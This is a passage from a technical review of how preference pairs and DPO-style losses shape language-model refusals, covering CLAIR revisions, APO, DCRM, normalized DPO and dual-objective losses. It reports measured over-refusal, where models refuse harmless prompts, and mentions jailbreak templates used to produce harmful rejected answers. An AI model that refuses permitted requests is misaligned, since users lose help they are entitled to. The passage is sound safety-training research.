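| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | larger rise than with the SFT term |

The filter kept 5% of the training set, which is about 19 pairs if the researchers used each of the benchmark's 440 instructions once. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more was kept.

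The last row of the table shows that filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, even though the chosen responses still lost a lot of probability. Likelihood displacement still occurred, but the filter seems to have changed where the probability went. Pairs of the same type tended to have high CHES scores, and pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have low ones, so the pairs left after filtering were probably mostly of the second kind. When the rejected response is a harmful answer, training makes harmful answers in general less likely, and the probability that leaves the chosen refusal can go to other refusals.

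This also makes the chosen response's log probability less useful as a warning sign. A developer who stopped training whenever it fell would have stopped the filtered run, which was making the model safer. Tracking the log probability together with the refusal rate on held-out prompts makes more sense.

A developer may not need CHES to get much of this benefit. The judge has already labelled every response, so discarding pairs whose labels match requires no further labelling. CHES could still be useful for ranking the remaining pairs, or for preference data in which no simple label separates good responses from bad ones.

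*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a study of capability loss under a length-normalized form of DPO, provides more recent evidence for the SFT term. The implicit reward of a response, which measures how far its log probability has moved from the reference model's, stayed between −0.072 and +0.052 for the chosen responses but fell to −14.2 for the rejected ones. Every run included the SFT term, so the study can't show how much the term contributed to keeping the chosen responses' rewards steady. The SORRY-Bench experiment did compare training with and without the term, and adding it turned a large fall into a rise.

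The main gap in all of these results is that they don't measure over-refusal. Razin and colleagues tested the models only on unsafe prompts, where more refusals always count as an improvement. The experiment shows convincingly that training on pairs of refusals can undo safety training, but it can't show that any of the remedies made the refusal boundary sharper.

### Too similar, or on the same side?

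Two refusals have more similar hidden states than the responses in an ordinary safety pair, and in the theory of displacement this similarity is the cause. Also unlike an ordinary pair, neither response complies with the request, so the loss can fall without the model becoming any less likely to comply. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because its same-type pairs had both properties and most of its mixed pairs had neither.

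To separate the effect of similarity from the effect of both responses being refusals, researchers would need a refusal and a compliant answer with almost identical wording. For example, the rejected response might begin "I can walk you through that" and the chosen one "I can't walk you through that." The theory gives reason to worry about such a pair because the responses share much of their text. But the rejected response complies, so the model has compliance to move away from. If training on pairs like this lowered refusal rates, similarity would be to blame. If it raised them, which side of the boundary each response falls on would matter more.

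Responses sampled from a chat model are unlikely to include many near-identical pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer. The harmful answer contains instructions that the refusal leaves out, so the two texts usually diverge after a few words, and only very short responses can differ by a single word. The CHES filter would also tend to remove such pairs. The SORRY-Bench result supports the conclusion that developers should not train on two refusals and expect the model to refuse more. It does not support the general warning against near-identical pairs that is sometimes drawn from it.

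### Recipes that put the responses on opposite sides

Several developers have published recipes that put a refusal in one half of each safety pair and a compliant answer in the other. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open model with 31.6 billion parameters, describes a recipe for both unsafe and safe prompts. For an unsafe prompt, the chosen response is safe and the rejected one is harmful. The developers obtained harmful responses either by wrapping the prompt in a jailbreak template, a text designed to get past a model's safety training, or by sending the prompt unchanged and using a safety classifier to catch the cases where a model complied. For a safe prompt, the chosen response is a normal answer that has passed the classifier, and the rejected one is an unnecessary refusal, which they produced by adding instructions to refuse.

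Five open models wrote candidates for every prompt. After filtering, the developers picked one chosen and one rejected response at random. Drawing at random from a shared pool helps protect against the problem Blank and colleagues found in Olmo's data, where the trained model learned a difference in habits between the models that wrote the responses. The protection is partial because a model that complies more often will supply more of the harmful responses.

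NVIDIA used these pairs to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, not for DPO. A reward model learns to tell two texts apart without making either more or less likely, so likelihood displacement does not arise at that stage. The recipe is good evidence of how a large developer builds pairs across the boundary, but not of the effects of training on them with DPO.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes using DPO with refusals written by the SFT model rather than by people. The developers blamed the unlikely wording of human-written refusals for making the model refuse too much.

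Their example suggests another possible cause. The prompt asks how to create a harmful computer virus. The human-written refusal apologises, declines to answer "this question for now" and invites the user to ask something else, a reply that would fit any question. The model's own refusal declines to give steps or guidance for creating viruses. A model that learns to prefer the human-written one doesn't learn from it what was wrong with the request, and could just as well produce it after a harmless one. If most of the human refusals were like this, their generality may have mattered as much as their unlikely wording, and specific refusals written by humans might have worked better. The report gives no refusal rates for either version, so the size of the effect is unknown.

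This may be compatible with the SORRY-Bench experiment, even though responses from other models worked well there. The chosen responses in that experiment gained probability, as one would expect if their wording started out unlikely and had room to rise. The Index developers blamed their trouble on forcing the model towards unlikely wording, but they were concerned about refusals of harmless requests, which Razin and colleagues did not measure. Training on refusals in unfamiliar wording could quite possibly make a model refuse more unsafe prompts and more safe ones too.

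DPO can also lower the quality of refusals. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, first with SFT and then with DPO on pairs that set a refusal against a compliant answer. After DPO, the models still refused every harmful prompt, and they refused only 11% of harmless ones. But while 32% or 45% of responses to harmful prompts were rated high or medium quality after SFT alone, depending on the training data, 94–95% of refusals were low quality after DPO, about the same as before any training.

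The paper concludes that the models learned how to refuse from SFT and when to refuse from DPO. Likelihood displacement would explain the lost quality if probability shifted from well-written refusals to clumsy ones. Refusal rates would still look perfect during this shift, but measuring the log probability of the chosen refusals would show whether it happened.

### Waiting for the model to make a mistake

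Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) give the most detailed recipe of this kind in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They trained the Swiss open model Apertus and several others on safety data in 44 languages, starting with SFT on refusals and helpful answers. They then used the resulting model to write the responses for DPO, with three for each harmful prompt and two for each harmless one. The model also wrote one more response under a system instruction to refuse. GPT-OSS-120B labelled all the responses.

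A harmful prompt produced a pair only if the model had spontaneously refused at least once and complied at least once. For a harmless prompt, the chosen response was a helpful answer and the rejected response was an unnecessary refusal. If the model had given no spontaneous refusal, the forced refusal took its place.

This gave 58,272 pairs for Apertus, but only 5,088, or about 9%, came from harmful prompts. The imbalance is clearest among prompts without a jailbreak wrapper. The SFT data had similar numbers of harmful and harmless examples of this type (20,724 and 22,413), but they led to 1,278 and 21,166 preference pairs, respectively. After SFT, the model never complied with most of the harmful prompts. The researchers chose not to fill the gap with harmful answers from another model.

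Pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer are hard to collect from a model that rarely complies with harmful requests. If a model complies with 2% of them and its lapses are spread evenly over all prompts, three samples per prompt will produce such a pair for about 6% of prompts. Getting a pair for half of the prompts would take about 35 samples each. Lapses are not spread evenly, as the SORRY-Bench figures suggest, so many prompts would give no pair even with 35 samples.

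Common unwanted behavior is far easier to collect. In a separate experiment, NVIDIA used DPO to stop a model from calling tools that did not exist, sampling 32 of the model's own solutions to each of 2,000 problems. Before training, the model made such calls on 8.33% of the questions in GPQA, a science benchmark. Fifty training steps reduced this to 0.7%. The sampling produced about 50,000 pairs, more than a safety developer could usually expect to collect, and NVIDIA later found that 10,000 or fewer were enough.

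The harmful pairs that Apertus produced, though few, may be valuable because they come from prompts that the model does not reliably refuse, and because it wrote both responses itself. The table shows results for three instruction-tuned models. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts in a multilingual version of the HarmBench test set that the model answers unsafely. The harmless twins use the same prompt templates, with innocent words in place of the harmful ones.

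| Model | Stage | Attack success | Harmless twins refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Before | 10.3% | 10.3% | 82.6% |
| | After SFT | 3.0% | 13.4% | 27.4% |
| | After SFT and DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 34.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Before | 21.5% | 2.7% | 52.5% |
| | After SFT | 4.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| | After SFT and DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before | 15.9% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
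| | After SFT | 1.7% | 14.1% | 35.7% |
| | After SFT and DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 24.8% |

On the matched prompts, DPO reduced both kinds of error for Apertus and Olmo. For Llama, it cut unnecessary refusals by more than half with almost no loss of safety. A sharper boundary should produce these results, which are the opposite of the SORRY-Bench result even though both teams trained on the models' own responses. The clearest difference between the studies is that Neuwinger and colleagues accepted only pairs with one response on each side of the boundary.

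Another difference is that the researchers added an SFT term on the chosen response, with a weight of 0.2. In more than 90% of their Apertus pairs, the chosen response was a helpful answer to a harmless prompt. The SFT term trains the model to imitate those answers, so it alone may account for some of the fall in over-refusal. The researchers did not run DPO without it.

The results on OR-Bench are worse. After DPO, Apertus and Olmo refused more of its supposedly harmless prompts than they had after SFT, and Olmo nearly returned to its original refusal rate. The researchers' judge model rated about 20% of these prompts as harmful, so the ideal score is not zero, but that cannot explain a rise from 26.4% to 49.8%. Language may be part of the explanation for Olmo. OR-Bench is in English, and Olmo's refusals of harmless English twins hardly changed during DPO, from 10.3% to 10.1%. Its improvement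 on the twins was almost entirely in other languages. Apertus did improve on the English twins, so its rise on OR-Bench needs a different explanation.

The harmless labels are also less reliable than the harmful ones. In a small study, safety experts who spoke the relevant languages agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They often disagreed with a harmless label because they thought the softened prompt was still harmful. If the training data has the same flaw, some pairs train the model to answer requests that many people would want it to refuse.

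### Borrowing the unsafe response

The Index approach takes the SFT model's ordinary reply to an unsafe request as the unsafe response, so it works only while that model still tends to comply. If the model already refuses, its ordinary reply and its reply under the system prompt would both be refusals, like the pairs that did the damage in the SORRY-Bench experiment. A developer can label the ordinary replies and drop the pairs where that reply is a refusal, but then most prompts give no pair, as happened with Apertus. A developer who needs more pairs for harmful prompts can get the unsafe response from somewhere else.

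Jailbreak templates and other models, as in NVIDIA's recipe, can supply a harmful answer to almost any prompt. But without the jailbreak text, a safe model usually assigns such an answer very low probability, which is a problem for DPO. As the last section described, pushing down an already unlikely response can squeeze probability towards whatever the model was most likely to write. If that is a refusal, the effect may be harmless or even useful on this prompt, but training on the pair does little to improve the model on requests where it still fails.

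The same issue affects the forced refusals in the Apertus data, though less severely. A system instruction can make almost any chat model refuse a harmless question, so nearly every plain harmless prompt produced a pair. These refusals are in the model's own style, and the models did refuse a fair number of harmless prompts after SFT, so a forced refusal is often close to a mistake the model already makes. Developers have no equally simple instruction that makes a well-trained model write a harmful answer in its own words, and a model that followed such an instruction would have a safety problem.

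## Revising a response as little as possible to make the chosen one

A developer can also make a preference pair by editing a response. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call their version of this method Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions, or CLAIR. The model to be trained answers a prompt, and a stronger model revises the answer. The original answer becomes the rejected response, and the revision becomes the chosen one. In their experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers and GPT-4-turbo revised them. The researchers instructed GPT-4-turbo to act as a teacher, to make the student's answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy every part that needed no correction.

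Lightly editing the rejected response to make the chosen one avoids most of the irrelevant differences that a model could learn by mistake. Some datasets contain many such differences. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for example, pairs two replies to the same Reddit post, and the replies may have little in common beyond the question they answer.

### Four datasets from the same prompts

To test this, the researchers built four datasets from 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They filtered out revisions that changed an answer's length too much, which left between 29,000 and 32,000 pairs in each dataset.

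| Dataset | Rejected response | Chosen response | Shared vocabulary | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | Llama's answer | GPT-4-turbo's revision of it | 43.1% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | Llama's worse answer | Llama's better answer | 39.1% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | Another model's worse answer | Another model's better answer | 18.1% | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | Llama's answer | GPT-4-turbo's own answer | 24.4% | 1,607 |

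Shared vocabulary is the number of tokens that appear in both responses, divided by the number that appear in either. The CLAIR pairs are the closest on both measures, but only slightly closer than two answers sampled from the same model. The average revision changed more than 1,100 characters, or about 180 words of English. CLAIR therefore tests moderately similar pairs, and its results don't show what happens when the two responses differ by a word.

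The most useful comparison is between CLAIR and Stronger Preferred. In both, Llama wrote the rejected response and GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen one. The main difference is that GPT-4-turbo had to keep as much of Llama's answer as it could for CLAIR, but wrote a new answer from scratch for Stronger Preferred.

### Anchored preference optimization

A preference label records which response is better, but not whether that response is good. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10, trained on pairs where the chosen answer deserves 8 and the rejected one 6. Making the chosen answers more likely could make this model worse. This matters in practice because models ranked below Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback. With CLAIR, by contrast, the chosen answer is usually better than what the model writes.

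DPO doesn't distinguish these cases, because its loss depends only on the margin. Anchored preference optimization (APO) is a family of losses that also specify which way each response's probability should move. Let

s_c = β · (log π(c|x) − log π₀(c|x))

be the change in the chosen response's log probability since training began, multiplied by β, and let s_r be the same quantity for the rejected response. The DPO loss is then −log σ(s_c − s_r), and the two APO losses are

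APO-zero = −σ(s_c) + σ(s_r)

APO-down = σ(s_c) − σ(s_c − s_r)

APO-zero pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. It suits pairs whose chosen response is better than the model's usual output. APO-down pushes both down, the rejected one further, and suits a model that is already better than its training data. With β at 0.1, the losses compare as follows:

| Change in log probability, chosen | Change in log probability, rejected | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
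|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| +20 | −20 | 0.018 | −0.762 | −0.101 |
| +80 | +40 | 0.018 | −0.018 | 0.018 |
| −40 | −80 | 0.018 | −0.018 | −0.964 |

The DPO loss is the same in the last three rows. The APO-zero loss has a separate, bounded term for each response, so a run that makes both responses much less likely ends with a loss barely lower than with no training. Making the rejected response less likely can reduce the loss by at most 0.5.

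APO-zero still can't guarantee that the chosen response gains probability, because the push to raise it and the push to lower the rejected response act on the same weights. Each push is strongest when its response's probability hasn't yet changed, and weakens as that probability moves in either direction. If the chosen response's probability has already fallen a long way, the push to raise it is weak.

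DPO and APO-zero update the model in exactly the same direction on the first step, but they diverge later. On 100 held-out pairs from each dataset, the changes in log probability under DPO at first resembled those under APO-zero, then dropped towards those under APO-down.

### Gains that depended on the loss

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 18 passes over each dataset. After every pass, they tested it on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers drawn from older benchmarks. The two versions have different questions. Before this training, Llama scored 41.45% on the June version and 40.5% on the August version. The table shows the change from these scores, in percentage points, at the best of the 18 checkpoints and on average over all of them.

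| Pairs | Loss | June, best | June, average | August, best | August, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | +5.95 | +4.39 |
| CLAIR | DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +5.05 | +2.77 |
| CLAIR | APO-down | −1.05 | −5.22 | −1.20 | −3.61 |
| On-policy judge | APO-down | +3.65 | +1.60 | +4.25 | +3.06 |
| On-policy judge | DPO | +4.00 | +0.56 | +5.20 | +2.71 |
| Off-policy judge | APO-down | +2.70 | +0.64 | +4.80 | +3.52 |
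| Off-policy judge | DPO | +1.10 | −0.74 | +4.30 | +2.85 |
| Stronger Preferred | DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 | −3.10 | −4.40 |
| Stronger Preferred | SFT | +2.45 | +0.49 | +5.05 | +2.73 |

The gain of 7.65 points closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo, but it is the most favourable result in the study. The averages are more reliable, because this gain comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, picked by their scores on the test questions. The June version has 988 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and picking the highest score favours checkpoints that scored well by chance.

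The results are good evidence for the argument behind CLAIR. Under DPO, CLAIR's average was 5.3 points above Stronger Preferred's in June and 7.2 points above it in August. SFT on GPT-4-turbo's unrevised answers improved the model, so the answers themselves were not bad training material. The damage came from contrasting them with Llama's answers, which differed from them in many irrelevant ways.

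The loss mattered about as much. With DPO, the CLAIR pairs did worse than pairs of Llama's own answers on the June version and about equally well on the August one. These results give a developer using plain DPO no reason to pay for revisions instead of sampling two answers and picking the better one. Replacing DPO with APO-zero raised the CLAIR average by 4.6 points in June and 1.6 in August. APO-down, which deliberately lowers the chosen response's probability, made the model worse on both versions. This is consistent with likelihood displacement causing DPO's poor results, although the researchers did not test that explanation separately. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, also describes displacement in very similar pairs as a limitation of DPO and reports a switch to a modified loss.

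CLAIR's advantage over ordinary pairs is smaller than the headline gain of 7.65 points. When each dataset is used with the loss that suits it best, CLAIR's average is 1.3 points above the next-best preference pairs in June and 0.9 in August. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares chat answers with those of a GPT-4 model, the on-policy judge pairs gained 7.6 points and CLAIR gained 5.1. More than half of the 7.65 points also came from the trivia questions, where Llama's score rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. Its score on the MMLU questions, which test academic knowledge, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

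The researchers also split each pair into two separate examples, so the two responses no longer had to appear in the same training step. This changes the APO-zero formula only by a constant, but the average gain on the CLAIR data became a loss of 1.49 points in June and shrank to a gain of 1.13 points in August. Splitting the on-policy judge pairs did not cause similar harm. Perhaps the opposing updates on the text the two responses share need to cancel within a step. But KTO, a related loss that also takes responses one at a time, averaged gains of 1.47 and 4.12 points on the split CLAIR data, so training on both responses in the same step can't be essential.

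Even after successful training on CLAIR pairs, Llama was still more likely to produce its original answers than the revisions. The revisions had started out so improbable that a large positive margin did not make up the difference. With a safety dataset, such a model would still be more likely to produce the rejected response than the chosen one.

### DCRM: wanted differences as a share of all differences

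Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, turned the argument about irrelevant differences into a score that a developer can compute for any pair. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

DCRM = (σ(m) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

where

- m is the chosen response's score from a reward model minus the rejected response's score, a stand-in for the wanted differences;
- e is the number of tokens that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other;
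- p is the absolute difference between the two log probabilities under the reference model.

For the small reward differences in these datasets, doubling m has almost the same effect on the score as halving the total distance. In a good pair, a small change improves the response a lot.

The researchers trained three small chat models with DPO on responses to 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat show how much the source of the pairs mattered:

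| Source of the pairs | Average edit distance (tokens) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 12.6% |
| Model's own responses, largest reward difference | 427 | 22.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, reward model picks the winner | 542 | 14.1% |
| The same pairs, Gemma always chosen | 542 | 13.3% |

The last two rows contain the same texts with different labels. When the reward model picked the winner, it chose Gemma's response in about 70% of pairs. Always choosing Gemma's response made Gemma's habits a perfectly reliable cue to the label. The trained model began using emojis throughout its answers, and its win rate, uncorrected for length, fell from 10.4% before training to 9.0%. Five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most were emoji tokens, and the same kinds of token were more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's. Blank and colleagues found the same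 hazard in Olmo's data, and the poor results for Stronger Preferred are consistent with it.

Across the training runs, DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval. Edit distance alone correlated at −0.51 and the reward difference alone at 0.43, so combining them helped somewhat. DCRM's correlation was lower on two other chat benchmarks, at 0.49 on Arena-Hard and 0.20 on MT-Bench.

Huang and Goyal also used DCRM to choose pairs. For each prompt they had five responses per source, and they picked the pair with the highest score instead of the one with the largest reward difference. The win rate of LLaMA-3.2-1B rose from 22.8% to 24.8% with its own responses, and from 20.0% to 24.5% with responses from Gemma and Mistral. LLaMA-2 hardly gained from reselecting pairs among its own responses, perhaps because they were already very similar.

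When the researchers dropped the reward difference from the formula and picked the two closest responses, LLaMA-2's win rate was 14.8%, compared with 22.4% using the full score. Selecting for similarity removes wanted differences along with unwanted ones unless another step preserves them. CLAIR has such a step because the reviser has to improve the answer, but searching a pool of samples for similar pairs does not include one.

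The formula would give an extremely high score to a one-word correction. Even if the reward difference were only a third of the average for LLaMA-2's own pairs, a one-token change could score about 50 times higher than those pairs. These experiments can't show whether the score is reliable in that range, because none of the reported datasets had an average edit distance below 197 tokens.

### Better chosen responses or a wider gap

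A revision by a stronger model makes the pair tighter and also supplies a better chosen response. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen response does most of the work. If C(y|x) is the probability that response y appears as a chosen response to prompt x, and R(y|x) the probability that it appears as a rejected one, they show that the model with the lowest DPO loss is

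p(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · (C(y|x)/R(y|x))^(1/β)

If chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the model learns nothing. The formula compares distributions, not the wording of individual pairs, so this result does not count against near-identical pairs. For example, if every chosen answer counts three Parisian restaurants and every rejected one counts two, the texts can be almost identical even though the two distributions do not overlap. The derivation also assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, which a response and its revision are not.

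A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt, and the researchers paired them in different ways to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had received only SFT. On UltraFeedback, when the best response was always chosen, the AlpacaEval score stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever response they rejected. When the worst was always rejected, the score rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen response improved. In a second set of runs, improving the chosen responses while keeping a similar gap between chosen and rejected added 7.1 to 8.7 points, but widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4.

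This agrees with part of the CLAIR result, since GPT-4-turbo's revisions gave Llama better answers to learn from. It doesn't explain why GPT-4-turbo's unrevised answers did so much harm under DPO. Pan and colleagues derive that DPO should behave roughly like SFT when good chosen responses stay fixed and the model in training keeps supplying new rejected ones, and they confirm this with scores of 37.6% and 35.8%. In Stronger Preferred, DPO and SFT had opposite effects. One likely reason is that Llama's rejected answers there stayed fixed for 18 passes, so DPO kept lowering the probability of old answers long after the model had changed. Another likely reason is that each response's source revealed whether it was chosen or rejected, whereas in Pan and colleagues' mixed pool, a model's responses could be either.

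*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* further limits the claim about chosen quality. DPO improved a model even when weaker models had written both responses, and once the chosen responses were about as good as the model's own, raising their quality brought little further improvement. Performance also stopped rising once the average quality gap between chosen and rejected responses reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. The two studies may be compatible, because widening the gaps in the experiments by Pan and colleagues would have had little effect if they were already wide enough.

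The same paper shows how DPO can exaggerate one consistent difference. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer responses with three bold section headings to responses with two. The model averaged 5.9 headings per response before training and 81.1 afterwards, when it made nearly every word a heading. When both responses in each pair had three headings, the average after training was 6.1. A small difference in the data can therefore produce a large change in the model. If a reviser added one short warning to every chosen answer, the trained model might start adding warnings everywhere.

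### From general ability to refusals

All of these results concern knowledge, reasoning and chat quality. None of the CLAIR or DCRM experiments measured whether a model refuses harmful requests or answers harmless ones, and models with similar general scores can differ greatly in safety.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO on pairs from several sources. With general prompts, average benchmark scores differed by at most one point depending on whether the chosen response came from GPT-4o or from the model itself. With safety prompts, the source mattered much more. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen response and the model wrote the rejected one, between 30% and 66% of jailbreak prompts succeeded, depending on the model. When a reward model picked the best and worst of the model's own responses, 1% to 29% succeeded.

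The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on those pairs dropped to nearly zero within a few steps, which suggests that the model had found a shortcut. Models were safest when trained on pairs that the classifier separated moderately well. Pairs that it could hardly separate gave worse results, probably because they contained too little information about safety. The shortcut remains unidentified. In a related dataset with human-chosen responses, attack success started at 51%, and matching the responses' lengths, cleaning up their formatting or matching their relevance to the prompt did not bring it below 49%.

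These findings extend the warning about uncontrolled differences to safety data and make revisions look better than a stronger model's own answers. But Wang and colleagues did not test revisions, which would still carry some of the stronger model's style. They also did not measure over-refusal, so some of their safest models may just have been more cautious.

The general data can also make a model less safe. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, training a model to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised its general average from 57.2 to 63.4. The trained model still refused about 96% of plain unsafe requests, but its resistance to jailbreaks fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. The larger Qwen model was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one, so its answers may have been worse examples of how to handle jailbreaks. A reviser could pass on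 its weaknesses in the same way, so a developer should test the reviser's safety before using it.

Unsafe answers are harder to revise minimally. GPT-4-turbo could correct the number of restaurants and leave the rest of the answer alone, but turning instructions for a virus into a refusal means deleting nearly all of them, which would produce an ordinary safety pair. Minimal revision is better suited to answers that are partly acceptable. If an answer about cleaning products includes directions for making a toxic gas, a reviser could replace the directions with a warning and keep the cleaning advice. It could also remove a needless lecture from the answer to a harmless question. Such pairs would teach a model what to leave out of an answer, which is only part of the refusal boundary.

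For teaching a model when to refuse or comply, keeping the response nearly constant is less practical than keeping something else constant, such as most of the prompt or, for an agent, the situation before it acts. The lesson about the loss applies more directly, because a chosen refusal written by revising another response may start out improbable, like GPT-4-turbo's revisions, and a loss that only widens its margin over the rejected response could leave it improbable.

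## Changing the loss so that the chosen response stays likely

A developer who wants to keep closely matched pairs can change the loss instead of the data. One option is APO, the family of losses that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used with CLAIR, and other researchers have proposed many more. Papers on these losses often fail to separate whether the chosen response stops losing probability from whether the trained model behaves better.

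### Adding an SFT term

The simplest repair adds the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss:

loss = DPO loss − λ · log π(c|x)

where λ is a positive weight that the developer sets. Raising the chosen response's probability now lowers the loss whatever happens to the rejected one. In a near-identical pair, DPO's two pushes largely cancel on the shared text, and after the edit they can leave a small net push downwards. The SFT term only pushes upwards, and its push doesn't fade as the margin grows. The drawback is that it also raises the rejected response, which contains most of the same text, so the DPO part has to do all the work of separating the two.

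DPOP, the loss that Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, is more selective. It subtracts a penalty from the margin only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

DPOP = −log σ( β · [ margin − λ · max(0, log π₀(c|x) − log π(c|x)) ] )

In the SORRY-Bench experiment, the SFT term kept refusal rates from falling. Results on general data are much less favourable. Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback with several losses. The table gives each model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with the change in its average score on seven tests of knowledge and common sense in brackets.

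| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% (−2.8) | 21.7% (−3.3) | 9.0% (−1.6) |
| DPO with an SFT term | 20.1% (+3.9) | 4.1% (+0.5) | 2.7% (−4.9) |
| DPOP | 18.2% (+0.8) | 15.9% (+1.4) | 4.4% (+1.3) |
| Normalized DPO | 25.5% (−1.0) | 25.0% (+3.0) | 9.9% (+0.7) |

With the SFT term, Llama's win rate fell to less than a quarter of its starting value. The model also gave the chosen response the higher implicit reward in only 38% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 75% after ordinary DPO. This is likely because the SFT term trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, most of which were written by models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A badly chosen λ may also have contributed, although the researchers tuned the settings on an earlier version of AlpacaEval.

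Imitation was much less risky in the SORRY-Bench experiment, where most of the chosen responses were the model's own refusals. The SFT term therefore suits safety pairs when the developer would be happy for the model to repeat the chosen responses word for word.

### Holding the pair's combined probability steady

The last row of the table is the method that Im and colleagues propose. Suppose a model gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the developer trains it to prefer the second to the first. DPO can lower both, in which case the third gains although it appears nowhere in the data. If the first two must keep a combined probability of 0.7, whatever the first loses goes to the second. Normalized DPO encourages this with a penalty:

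penalty = λ · ( log [ (q(c) + q(r)) / (q₀(c) + q₀(r)) ] )²

Here q(c) is π(c|x) raised to the power of one over the response's length in tokens, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and q₀ is the same quantity for the reference model. Because of the square, the penalty discourages both increases and decreases in the combined probability. Unlike the SFT term, it doesn't reward the model for imitating the chosen response ever more closely.

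With the penalty, the chosen responses kept roughly the same probability throughout training. The changes for most tokens were similar to those under DPO, but the few extreme drops that account for much of the displacement became smaller. The researchers' analysis of the gradient suggests that this is because the least likely tokens dominate the penalty's effect, so it mainly raises the probability of the tokens that have fallen furthest. They also length-normalized the DPO part of the loss, but removing only the penalty lowered the AlpacaEval scores, so the penalty contributes. The same penalty gave mixed results with SimPO, a related method without a reference model.

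This penalty could suit pairs of two refusals, because holding their combined probability steady would leave less probability to shift to a harmful answer. But it would protect one-sentence refusals much better than long explanations. If one token's log probability drops by 10 in both responses, the penalty is λ when each has ten tokens and only 0.01λ when each has a hundred. Im and colleagues did not test refusals of either length.

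### Giving shared words less weight

Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, change how much each token counts. They argue that when a token appears in both responses in similar contexts, DPO pushes it up and down at once, which slows learning and blurs the distinction between the responses. Their method, AAO, scores each token by its similarity S to the closest token in the other response, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives it the weight

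- (1 − S)² if S is above an upper threshold;
- 1 if S is between the two thresholds;
- 1 + S if S is below the lower threshold.

A small added network learns the thresholds during training. A word that occurs in both responses has the maximum similarity, so its weight is at or near zero. After a one-word edit, only the edited word would have much weight, so a long shared ending would no longer lower the chosen response's probability, as it did in the tweet experiment by Yuan and colleagues.

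The similarity score makes this method less reliable than it sounds. The score comes from the model's embedding layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence. "Two" and "three" probably have similar vectors, as do "can" and "cannot", so the method may down-weight the edited words along with the text around them. The published formula also rescales each token's similarities by that token's own highest and lowest values, which would give every token a score of 1. The researchers more likely used the version in the accompanying description, which rescales over all similarities between the two responses.

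For their safety test, Li and colleagues trained on Anthropic's preference data and used the classifier Llama Guard to judge responses to harmful prompts. The share of harmless responses rose from 83.1% with DPO to 91.3% with AAO for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and from 96.1% to 98.4% for the instruction-tuned version. Mistral-7B, which was already safer, gained two points or less. With random weights, the base Llama model reached only 83.4%, so varying the weights doesn't by itself explain the gain.

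AAO's result may not come from the weighting alone. Its auxiliary loss includes an SFT term, −log π(c|x), and the researchers tested that loss's contribution only on general chat benchmarks. They also did not test harmless prompts, so the trained models may simply refuse more. They present a plot as evidence that AAO relieves squeezing, but they describe DPO as lowering the probability of the most likely token and raising that of others, which is the reverse of the effect that Ren and Sutherland described.

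### Teaching refusal and suppressing harm separately

In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO suppresses harmful responses more than it teaches refusal. DPO raises the likelihood of the refusal and lowers that of the harmful response, and it scales both updates by σ(−β · margin). With β at 0.5, the value they used, this factor drops from 0.5 at the start to 0.007 when the margin reaches 10. A model can reach that margin by making the harmful response less likely alone, and further training then does little to make the refusal more likely.

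Their loss, DOOR, gives each response its own term:

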